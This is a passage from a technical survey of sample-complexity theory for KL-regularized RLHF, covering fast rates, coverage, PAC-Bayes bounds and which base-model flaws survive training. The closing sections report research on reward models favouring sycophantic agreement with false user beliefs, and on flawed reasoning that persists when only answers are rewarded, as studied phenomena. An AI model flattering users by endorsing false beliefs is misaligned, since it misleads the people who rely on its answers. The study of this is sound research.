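If the base gives a response once in 10,000 samples and other responses provide no information about its reward, D² is at least 10,000. But if the reward is a weighted sum of d features, ratings of common responses can reveal the weights, which also determine the rewards of rare responses. A well-chosen reference policy then has D² of order d.

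### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues obtain the fast rate with an algorithm that collects data twice:

1. Sample m prompts and responses from the base, collect a noisy reward for each, and fit a reward function by least squares. Compute the regularized optimum for this first estimate.
2. Sample n more responses from that intermediate policy and collect their rewards. Refit the reward function on all the data and output the regularized optimum for the new estimate.

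The first stage only has to bring the reward error down to at most β for every response the base can give, which takes about D²/β² examples. The probabilities that the intermediate policy and π_γ assign to any response then differ by a factor of at most e⁴ ≈ 55, so data from the intermediate policy cover π_γ up to a constant. The second stage needs about 1/(βε) examples, because the bound is 1/β times a squared error that falls as 1/n.

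In full, for rewards between 0 and B, the two stages need on the order of

m = (D²B²/β²) log N and n = (B²/(βε)) log N

examples, where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate reward function closely. The log N term measures how complex the class of candidates is. Coverage affects only the first stage, so the total cost of poor coverage does not grow as ε shrinks. In the older bound, the coverage factor multiplied 1/ε².

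The ratio of 1/ε² to 1/(βε) is β/ε. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes rewards are on a scale of about 1.

| β | ε | Slow rate, 1/ε² | Fast rate, 1/(βε) | First stage, D²/β², if D² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

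The 1/(βε) term is the larger of the two only when ε is below β/D². If D² were 1,000 instead of 10, the first stage at β = 0.1 would take 100,000 examples, and the saving at ε = 0.001 would shrink from about 90-fold to about ninefold. In the last row, the anchor is so weak that the first stage alone takes more examples than the slow rate would.

Collecting data in two stages is convenient when people provide the ratings, because the developer has to update the model only once during collection. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small simulation with five possible responses, ten-dimensional prompts and a uniform reference policy. Splitting the examples equally between the two stages gave a much smaller error than sampling the same number from the reference policy alone. The simulation illustrates the benefit of the second stage but does not test the theory on a language model.

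The additive form depends on the coverage measure. If the assumption instead limits probability ratios for policies within a KL divergence of 2B/β of the base, the coverage factor in their bound is multiplied by 1/(βε). They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this extra factor.

### A limit on any algorithm

The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in general. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, some problems require at least on the order of

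min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

examples, whatever the learner does.

The hard problems have M equally likely prompts with two possible responses each. One response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + c, the other with probability 1/2, and the learner must find the better one separately for each prompt. This takes about 1/c² examples per prompt, or M/c² in total. When c is small compared with β, the loss from not learning which response is better is c²/β, up to constants. Setting this loss to ε gives c² = βε and a total of M/(βε) examples. When c is large compared with β, the penalty hardly affects the choice, so the loss is about c and the total is M/ε². There are N = 2^M possible answers across all the prompts, so log N is proportional to M.

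The lower bound therefore matches how the two-stage algorithm's number of examples depends on β and ε, once ε is small enough for the second stage to dominate. It also shows that the speed-up ends when β is no larger than about ε, because the penalty is then too weak to help and the number of examples returns to 1/ε².

### Learning online

In online learning, the policy improves while it collects data, so its mistakes along the way also count. The usual measure is regret, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over T rounds. Regret grows as √T if the shortfall in round t is about 1/√t, but only as log T if the shortfall is about 1/t.

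Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this setting that doesn't assume the base has good coverage. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose value is uncertain, then computes the regularized optimum for these increased rewards. The learner therefore tries uncertain responses more often until it has learned their value, and this exploration replaces the coverage assumption. Up to constants, the bound is (d/β) log(NT), where d, the eluder dimension, measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier data can still mispredict new data.

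Zhao and colleagues (2025) motivate their work by noting that an early Claude model and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning usually needs. This is weak evidence for the effect of the penalty, because both models also started from capable pretrained networks.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, settled the simplest case almost completely. In a multi-armed bandit there is no prompt, only K actions with unknown average rewards. Their version of KL-UCB gives an action that it has tried N_a times a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/N_a), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. They found two regimes:

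| Anchor strength | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| β above √(K/T) | (K/β) log²T | (K/β) log T |
| β below √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

The table leaves out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors. A learner that divides T rounds equally among K actions tries each one T/K times, so its estimate of each average reward is off by about √(K/T). The switching point is where β is about equal to this error. The anchor speeds up learning when β is above that point. Below it, the regret no longer depends on β and is about the same as without an anchor.

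For 10 actions and 100,000 rounds, the switch occurs at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, K/β is 100, compared with 1,000 for √(KT). However, log²T is about 133, so with all constants set to 1, the upper bound is higher for the strong anchor than for the weak one. The difference in growth rates is certain, but these bounds do not show a saving in a run of this length.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner has a fixed set of examples and cannot test new responses, so it needs to be cautious about responses that are rare in the data. If it overestimates their reward, training will push the policy toward them, and no further data will correct the mistake.

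In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse a pessimistic algorithm called KL-PCB. For each prompt and response, it computes the average observed reward and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for responses with fewer examples. It then computes the regularized optimum for these reduced rewards.

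Pessimism also relaxes the coverage requirement. The data no longer have to cover every response or every policy, only the regularized optimum. The measure of this single-policy coverage, or concentrability, is

C* = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

the largest factor by which the regularized optimum raises the probability of any response. With S prompts, A responses per prompt and n examples drawn from the base, the error of KL-PCB is about SAC*/(βn) when β is above √(SAC*/n), and about √(SAC*/n) when β is below it. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match in both regimes up to logarithms. In the weak-anchor regime, the difficulty is closely related to that of problems in which several actions tie for best, the kind of tie that a strong penalty resolves.

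C* itself depends on the strength of the anchor. In the earlier example, where the base gives a good answer 10% of the time, C* is 4.5 at β = 0.5 and 9.4 at β = 0.2. The effect is much larger for rare responses. Suppose only one response earns a reward of 1, and the base gives it once in a million samples. At β = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives it 2% of the time and C* is about 21,600. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives it 99.8% of the time and C* is about 998,000. A stronger anchor thus makes coverage easier partly because the regularized optimum rarely gives the rare response, even though it is the best one.

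Some algorithms reach the fast rate without optimism or pessimism, but their guarantees are much weaker for small β. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, the offline bound for a greedy method that uses its reward estimate without adjustment contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Forward KL and multi-step problems

The reverse KL is not the only penalty with a fast rate. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the base's responses instead of the trained model's, so it grows large when the trained model drops something the base often does. Its optimum for a given prompt is

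π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a poor response therefore falls only in proportion to β as the anchor weakens, instead of exponentially. In the 10% example at β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum still gives flawed answers 9% of the time, compared with 0.04% for the reverse KL.

In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved the first upper bounds of order 1/ε for this penalty. Earlier proofs relied on a form of curvature that the forward KL lacks, so the new proof uses a different argument, again with pessimistic rewards. For S prompts and A responses, their algorithm needs about (C*)²SA/(βε) examples, while their lower bound is SA/(βε). The two bounds depend on ε and β in the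 same way but differ by a factor of (C*)², so it remains open how much coverage matters. With this penalty too, the slow rate applies when the anchor is weak.

The results also extend to problems in which a policy takes several actions in sequence and each action affects what happens next. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues includes a logarithmic regret bound for this case, with an extra factor of H² for H steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, from October 2026, covers Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action and updates its estimates one observation at a time. A simple version achieves the 1/ε rate without pessimism, but its bound includes a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10 trillion for five steps and β = 1. Adding pessimism removes the exponential factor and leaves H⁷SAC*/(βε), where C* now compares how often the optimal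 policy and the data visit each situation and action. H⁷ is still 78,125 for five steps, so the guarantee is far from practical for long tasks.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

All of these theorems describe an idealised learner. The analyses of general reward functions assume that the true reward belongs to a class the learner knows in advance. If the true reward is outside that class, some error will remain however much data the learner has, and the squared-error argument no longer shows that the shortfall goes to zero. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* mentions a 2026 study by Hong and colleagues on learning when the class is wrong, but most of the results it surveys do not cover that case.

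The theorems for single responses also assume that the learner can compute the regularized optimum exactly for any estimated reward. In practice, developers approximate it with many small updates to a neural network, and the bounds do not include the resulting error. The theorems further assume that rewards fall within a known range. A developer can clip the output of a separate reward model, but Zhao and colleagues note that the assumption does not carry over to DPO, which fits the policy directly.

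The constants in a bound can matter more than its rate. When the data are comparisons between two responses, the two-stage bounds of Zhao and colleagues contain a factor of e^B instead of B², where B is the range of the rewards. This is because raters nearly always prefer a response whose reward is much higher, so a comparison gives little information about how much higher it is. The factor e^B is about 2.7 for B = 1, 148 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10. It appears in the bounds with or without the fast rate, and previous bounds for preference data contain similar factors.

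The measures of complexity are also hard to apply to language models. Bounds that count every prompt and response are useless when there are so many possible responses. Bounds that use log N avoid this problem, but in standard classes such as linear functions, log N grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. Applied directly to a network with billions of parameters, such a bound would require billions of examples, whereas InstructGPT used tens of thousands of prompts. The theory is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement changes with β and ε than for predicting how much data a developer needs.

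These bounds measure error on the regularized objective, so they leave out the regularization bias. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on that objective may not have the best possible regret in the ordinary sense, and that analyses that measure reward alone still require on the order of 1/ε² examples.

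## Does the saving survive when success is measured by reward alone?

In the worst case, the faster rate disappears. To come close to the best possible reward, a developer has to weaken the anchor as data accumulate. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall in reward then falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, as it does without an anchor. A good base can still reduce the number of examples needed by a constant factor, which depends on how far the base is from a good policy.

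### A fast objective and a slow loss

The same split appears in a much simpler method, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM predicts an example's label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of a weighted sum w·x of the example's features. Training minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² that pulls the weights toward zero. Zero corresponds to the base, and λ corresponds to β.

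Sridharan, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, proved that this objective always converges at the fast rate. Let L(w) be the expected loss, F(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² the expected objective, w* the weights that minimise F, and ŵ the weights that minimise the objective on n examples. If no feature vector is longer than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

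F(ŵ) − F(w*) ≤ 8B²(32 + log(1/δ)) / (λn).

At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 280B²/(λn). The proof relies on the curvature of the penalty and does not assume low noise. Weights whose objective is within g of the minimum must lie within √(2g/λ) of w*, so their loss on any example differs from that of w* by at most B√(2g/λ). The variance of this difference is therefore at most proportional to g, as in the Bernstein condition with κ = 1.

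The loss L converges more slowly than the penalised objective F, because w* minimises F and not L. At w*, the loss has slope −λw*, which cancels the slope of the penalty. With n examples, ŵ typically misses w* by about 1/√n. F rises by the square of that distance, or about 1/n, while L can change in proportion to the distance, or about 1/√n.

Sridharan and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data that had 300 features, each drawn uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The sign of the first feature determined the label in the third of examples where its absolute value exceeded 1, and the other labels were random. With λ fixed at 0.8, the objective approached its minimum at roughly 1/n, while the loss approached L(w*) at roughly 1/√n. Even comparing the loss with L(w*) is a lenient test, because L(w*) already includes the bias that the penalty causes.

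### The oracle inequality

For a stricter test, compare ŵ with any fixed weights w°, such as those of the best classifier. The loss L(ŵ) is at most F(ŵ), and F(w*) is at most F(w°), so

L(ŵ) ≤ L(w°) + [F(ŵ) − F(w*)] + (λ/2)‖w°‖².

This is an oracle inequality, a guarantee relative to a predictor that only an all-knowing oracle could identify. The bracketed term is the estimation error, which is at most a constant times B²/(λn) and shrinks as λ grows. The last term comes from the penalty and grows with λ. The error bound and the last term are equal when λ is proportional to B/(‖w°‖√n). The excess loss is then at most proportional to B‖w°‖/√n, so the fast 1/n rate for the objective becomes a slower 1/√n rate for the loss.

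The fast rate is still useful in the proof. If the objective converged only at the older rate of 1/√n, the same calculation would give (B²‖w°‖²/n)^(1/3). With B‖w°‖ = 1 and a million examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

The best λ depends on the length of w°, which nobody knows in advance. Sridharan and colleagues show that a λ proportional to B/√n works without knowing it, but the guarantee is worse by a factor of about ‖w°‖ when w° is long. In a second experiment on the artificial data, they set λ to √(300/n), which is 0.55 for 1,000 examples and 0.17 for 10,000. With this λ, the loss approached that of the best weights of any length, in line with the inequality.

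### The same balance for a KL penalty

The argument carries over to language models almost unchanged. Let J be the regularized objective and π° any policy chosen for comparison, such as the one that always gives the best answer. Since J(π°) is at most J(π*) and the penalty on π̂ is never negative,

reward of π° − reward of π̂ ≤ β KL(π°‖π_ref) + [J(π*) − J(π̂)].

Suppose that the estimation error in the bracket is at most C/(βn), the fast rate, where C collects the constants and the factors for complexity and coverage. Writing KL for KL(π°‖π_ref), the sum β KL + C/(βn) is smallest at

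β = √(C/(n·KL)),

where it equals 2√(C·KL/n).

If the base gives the best answer 10% of the time and π° always gives it, the divergence is 2.3 nats. With C = 10 and 10,000 examples, the best β is 0.021, and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.096. Lowering that limit to 0.0096 takes a million examples and a β of 0.0021.

### Why the balancing β is usually too small for the fast rate

This calculation assumes that the fast rate holds at the balancing β. In the offline bounds of Ji and colleagues, the fast rate holds when β is above √(C/n), where C = SAC*. The balancing β is this threshold divided by √KL, so it is high enough only if KL is at most 1. When KL is 2.3 nats, the balancing β is about a third below the threshold.

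Below the threshold, the estimation error is about √(C/n) for every β. Weakening the anchor therefore reduces the β KL term without adding estimation error, so the best guarantee, √(C/n), comes from letting β go to zero. With all constants set to 1, the balanced anchor beats this only if 2√KL is less than 1, meaning π° is within a quarter of a nat of the base. If π° always gives the best answer, this requires the base to give that answer at least 78% of the time already.

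Worst-case bounds therefore show no gain over a vanishing anchor unless the base needs little improvement. A better analysis could improve the constants but not the rate, because responses with nearly equal rewards are still hard to rank.

For tasks with many steps, β can be even further below the fast-rate range. In Liu's analysis, if the reference policy chooses uniformly among A actions and about H steps matter, the regularized optimum is within βH log A of the best policy. To keep this bound below ε, β must be about ε/(H log A), but the fast rate needs a β of at least about ε. For 10 steps and 4 actions, β would be about 14 times too small.

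In Liu's simulations of a small problem with H = 40, the error on the regularized objective fell as 1/√N up to about H³/β² samples per state and action, and as 1/N after that. That threshold is 64,000 samples for β = 1 and 6.4 million for β = 0.1. Cutting β tenfold therefore reduces the bias, but it takes 100 times as many samples to reach the faster rate.

### The floor at a fixed β

With β fixed at 0.5, the example with 10% good answers in the base keeps its reward shortfall of 0.55 however large n grows.

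In online learning, this shortfall recurs in every round, which supports Ji and colleagues' warning about ordinary regret. Over 100,000 rounds at β = 0.5, a learner that quickly finds the regularized optimum earns about 55,000 less reward than it would by always giving the good answer, even though its regularized regret grows only logarithmically. A good unregularized learner choosing between two answers loses on the order of √(2 × 100,000), or about 450.

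How far β has to fall depends on how much better the good answer is. If its reward is higher by g, the regularization bias in this example is 9g/(9 + e^(g/β)). For a given β, the bias is largest when g is about 2.1β, where it equals about 1.1β. It is smaller for lower g because each flawed answer loses less reward, and for higher g because the regularized optimum gives the flawed answer much less often.

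| Bias allowed | Largest β if the good answer is better by 1 | Largest β if the difference could be anything up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |

When the difference in reward between the answers is large and known, β barely has to fall, so the anchor can stay strong enough for the fast rate. But such problems are also easy without an anchor, since a few dozen ratings of each answer are enough to show which is better.

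Some fast-rate guarantees become informative only when the anchor is so strong that the trained model can barely improve on its base. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* notes that setting the anchor strength β in proportion to H², where H is the number of steps, would control the exponential factor in its simpler bound. The total reward is at most H, so with β = H², training changes the odds between two actions by a factor of at most e^(1/H). With five steps, a 10% chance of the better action would rise to at most about 12%.

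### The base as a prior

Liu's bound on the estimation error is the same for every reference policy, good or bad, because the learner in that setting can sample any action in any situation. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), by contrast, are tighter when the starting point is good. They apply to learners that choose at random among candidates, and they grow with the distance between the learner's final probabilities and a prior fixed before the data arrive.

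Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives a simple case. Suppose that each of n examples gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1. The learner picks each candidate with probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the candidate's average score. This is the regularized optimum with observed rewards in place of true ones. Averaged over datasets, its shortfall in true reward against any distribution π° over the candidates is at most

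β KL(π°‖prior) + 1/(8βn).

The bound concerns reward alone and holds for every β. The best β is 1/√(8n·KL), which gives a shortfall of √(KL/(2n)), so reaching a shortfall of ε takes KL/(2ε²) examples. The rate is still slow, but the number of examples is proportional to the divergence between the prior and the policy that the learner should find.

Take a million possible answers, and let π° always give the best one. The table shows what a shortfall of 0.05 requires.

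| Prior probability of the best answer | Divergence (nats) | Examples needed | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (uniform prior) | 13.8 | 2,763 | 0.0018 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 461 | 0.011 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 4,145 | 0.0012 |

A learner that picks the answer with the highest average score, with no anchor, has the same guarantee as in the first row. The data requirement falls to a sixth if the base gives the best answer 10% of the time, and rises by half if the base gives it once in a billion samples. These changes are small compared with the differences in probability because the divergence depends only on the logarithm of that probability.

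The same divergence limits how much the anchor can reduce reward. At β = 0.01, this limit on the regularization bias, β KL, is 0.02 for the 10% base and 0.21 for the one-in-a-billion base. The anchor saves data and reduces reward only slightly when good answers are common under the base, but when they are very rare it can increase the data needed and reduce reward more.

The developer also has to choose β without knowing which row applies. Alquier points out that with a non-uniform prior, the best setting depends on which candidate turns out to be best. The same problem arises with an SVM, where the best setting depends on the length of w°.

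Reward itself can converge at a 1/n rate if the problem satisfies the Bernstein condition, as it does when the best candidate never fails. A theorem in Alquier's introduction then bounds the shortfall by 4 KL/n at β = 2/n, which is 9.2/n for the 10% base and 55/n for a uniform prior. This fast rate comes from the Bernstein condition rather than the penalty, and β still has to fall as data accumulate.

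### When only the chosen answer gets a score

The table assumes that every example gives a score for every candidate. In reinforcement learning, a language model normally gets a reward only for the answer it gave. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that favouring some answers in advance has a far larger downside in that setting.

A learner chooses among 10 actions over 10,000 rounds. Its regret against an action is the reward it loses compared with always choosing that action. If the learner sees the scores of all actions, its worst-case regret against an action with prior weight ρ is about √(10,000 log(1/ρ)). With equal weights, this is 152 for every action. Putting half the weight on one action cuts the regret against it to 83 and raises the regret against each of the others only to 170.

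If the learner sees only the score of the action it chose, treating all 10 actions equally over 10,000 rounds gives a regret of about √(10 × 10,000), or 316. Halving the regret against one favourite, to 158, at least doubles the worst-case regret against some other action, to about 633. These figures leave out constants. In the extreme case, keeping the regret against one action constant makes the regret against every other action grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

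A reward model reduces this problem if the rated answers reveal something about the others.

Learning from logged data has the same limitation. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) uses the policy that collected the data as the prior, much as RLHF uses the base. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) derives a penalty for moving away from that policy that significantly improved on existing methods in its experiments. Its bound divides the KL divergence by τ(n − 1) instead of n, where τ is the lowest probability the estimator allows for a logged action, so rare actions require more data.

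*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the balancing argument to preference comparisons between answers sampled from the base. Its method adds a χ² penalty, which grows with the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the trained model's answers. When the trained model is compared with a policy that always gives one answer, and that answer has probability p under the base, the terms to balance are β/p and 1/(βn), up to constants. Balancing them gives √(1/(pn)), so the data requirement is proportional to 1/p instead of log(1/p). That factor is 10 instead of 2.3 for the 10% base, and a billion instead of 20.7 for the rarest case.

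A plain KL penalty can do even worse, because the C in the balancing argument is not constant. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to e^(1/β), compared with about 1 + 1/β under the χ² penalty. At β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. As β falls, the KL optimum can therefore depend heavily on answers that the data barely cover.

In the paper's example with n comparisons, the base gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, half the time, and each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, once in 2n samples. The data often contain neither rare answer, so the learner may mistake the worthless one for the best. When that happens and β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the worthless answer about half the time or more. That limit is 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons and still 0.036 for a million, so β cannot safely fall as 1/√n. Larger values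 of β avoid this failure but leave more bias, and in an extended version of the example no value works well. The pessimistic rewards in KL-PCB address the same problem.

### Guarantees for real language models

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound for RLHF in which the divergence from the prior appears only in the sampling error, which falls as 1/√n. A separate term covers the reward model's errors on the new policy's responses, and using more prompts does not reduce this term.

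Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained numerical guarantees for models with billions of parameters that train on checkable tasks. Their prior covers possible changes to the base's parameters, and its probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the compressed description of the change. For a change of b bits, m training prompts and many sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy is, with 95% confidence, at least the training accuracy minus

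√((b log 2 + 2 log b + log 40) / (2m)).

With 10,000 prompts, this margin is 6 percentage points for a change of 100 bits and 19 points for 1,000 bits. For the millions of bits in an ordinary update, the guarantee would be worthless.

Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for very small changes. They trained one copy of the base in a standard way, trained a second copy to imitate the first while adjusting very few numbers, and then rounded those numbers. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first copy's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base's and within 6–11% of the tuned model's measured accuracy.

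These guarantees concern reward alone, and their margin shrinks at the slow rate. They show that a modest amount of data can be enough when the trained model stays close to a capable base. However, "close" here means that the change in parameters has a short description. The bound holds whether or not training used a KL penalty, so the results are not evidence for any particular β.

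## Which flaws of the base model survive, and how strongly?

How much of a flaw survives anchored training depends on how common it is in the base, how much it reduces reward and how strong the anchor (β) is. If flawed responses always receive Δ less reward than sound ones, the flaw's log-odds are Δ/β lower at the regularized optimum than in the base. A flaw unrelated to reward keeps its base rate at every β, and a flaw associated with high reward becomes more common.

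### The log-odds formula

The normalising factor Z(x) in the formula for the regularized optimum cancels when we compare two responses, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose that the base gives a flawed response to some prompt with probability p, that all sound responses earn the same reward, and that all flawed ones earn Δ less. Then

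log-odds of the flaw at the optimum = log( p/(1 − p) ) − Δ/β.

Reducing a flaw's frequency from 10% to 0.1% requires a Δ/β of about 4.7, and reducing it from 90% to 0.1% requires about 9.1. If the flaw lowers the reward by one point, β is about 0.21 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

| Flaw rate in the base | Δ/β = 1 | Δ/β = 2 | Δ/β = 5 | Δ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 55% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
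| 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.0005% |

Common flaws are the most persistent. At Δ/β = 2, a flaw that appears in 10% of responses becomes 85% rarer, but a flaw that appears in 90% of responses becomes only 39% rarer.

Flaws that lower the reward only slightly also persist. If a flaw lowers the reward by 0.1, reducing its frequency from 90% to 0.1% requires a β of 0.011. At that β, mistakenly adding 0.1 to the reward for another flaw promotes that flaw just as strongly.

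Setting the log-odds to zero gives the β at which flawed and sound responses are equally common. For a flaw with a base rate of 90%, this β is 0.46Δ. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good responses, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The base model was much more likely to produce the lower-reward one, and the formula predicted that the trained policy would switch to the other at β = 0.132. The switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

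They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. With an anchor that weak, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Almost any consistent penalty then removes a flaw at the optimum, and the flaws that remain are mainly those that leave the reward unchanged or raise it.

### Flaws that cost no reward

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in tasks with an automatic check, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0.

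Suppose a base model fails a mathematics problem 90% of the time, reaches the right answer through a faulty argument 9% of the time, and reaches it through a sound argument 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives the right answer in 99.96% of responses, but nine in ten of those still contain a faulty argument, up from 9% of all responses to 90%. Lowering β further cannot change the ratio of faulty to sound arguments among correct answers.

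Actual training can make the imbalance worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a simple learner with one adjustable score per outcome and no penalty. An outcome's score rises at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster. Applying the paper's equations to the mathematics example gives a ratio of faulty to sound arguments that rises from 9:1 to about 240:1 as failures drop from 90% to 1%.

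Sinha and colleagues blame this collapse on reward maximisation itself and see the KL penalty as only opposing it. The penalty still helps here, because the exact optimum of the penalised objective keeps the ratio at 9:1. It preserves the base's preference for faulty arguments but stops training from exaggerating it.

Some networks cannot represent the regularized optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before. Training with a weak penalty pushed the share of valid outputs close to 100% for all eight random base models, but variety collapsed. The trained policies ended farther from the target distribution than other policies that the same kind of model could represent. This is a reason for caution about the formula, but it doesn't show how far large language models depart from it, because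 they are far more flexible than bigram models.

### Flaws that go with high reward

Rewards usually vary among flawed responses and among sound ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact identity for the general case. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight.) Let g(y) be 1 for a flawed response and 0 for a sound one, and let w = exp(r/β). For each prompt,

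E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w].

The identity follows because the average of g at the optimum is E_ref[gw]/E_ref[w], and subtracting E_ref[g] leaves the covariance of g and w divided by E_ref[w]. It holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including measures of degree.

For a flaw that is either present or absent, let m₁ be the average of w over the base's flawed responses and m₀ its average over the sound ones. The change in the flaw's rate is then

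p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E_ref[w].

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the flaw by m₁/m₀, which equals e^(−Δ/β) when the reward gap is constant. The flaw becomes rarer if m₁ is below m₀, keeps its base rate if they are equal, and becomes more common if m₁ is higher. The faulty arguments in the example become more common because most of the alternatives are wrong answers that earn no reward.

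The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base almost never or almost always shows the flaw. Shapira and colleagues infer that little amplification is possible when the base is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes.

With a strong anchor, average rewards determine whether a flaw becomes more or less common, because exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. With a weak anchor, a few very high rewards can dominate the averages m₁ and m₀. Suppose that half of the base's responses have a flaw. Every sound response gets a reward of 1, while 95% of flawed responses get 0 and the other 5% get 3. The average reward is then 0.15 for flawed responses and 1 for sound ones. At β = 1 the flaw falls from 50% to 42%, but at β = 0.5 it rises to 74%, a reversal that an audit comparing only average rewards would miss.

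Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, with U^(n−1) replacing exp(r/β) in the covariance. Here U is the share of the base's responses that score no higher than the given one. A flaw that is common among the top-scoring responses therefore becomes more frequent as n grows.

### How raters' preferences amplify sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues trace its growth to the comparisons that train the reward model. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those comparisons exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response.

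A modest rater preference can have a large effect when β is small. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such comparison, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of agreement. If the base agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, the optimum agrees 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1.

However, a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Raters may mildly prefer most agreeing responses but overwhelmingly reject a few, which can pull the average reward for agreement below the average for correction.

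Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set built on sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and others challenged the model's earlier answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed the model to agree with the user in 64 responses and to correct the user in another 64. They scored all 128 responses with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

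On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. The two instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses, so part of the gap could come from the reward models giving higher scores to encouraging or confident language.

The sign of the gap predicted how sycophancy changed under stronger optimization. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model. The best-of-n test is stronger evidence for the mechanism because it changes only the amount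 of selection.

The problem also affects traits other than agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on several biases and found that the models' preferences contradicted the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. Such errors can make Δ negative, so that training strengthens a flaw that people would have penalized.

### A correction that stops at the base's own rate

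Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that prevents amplification. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)).

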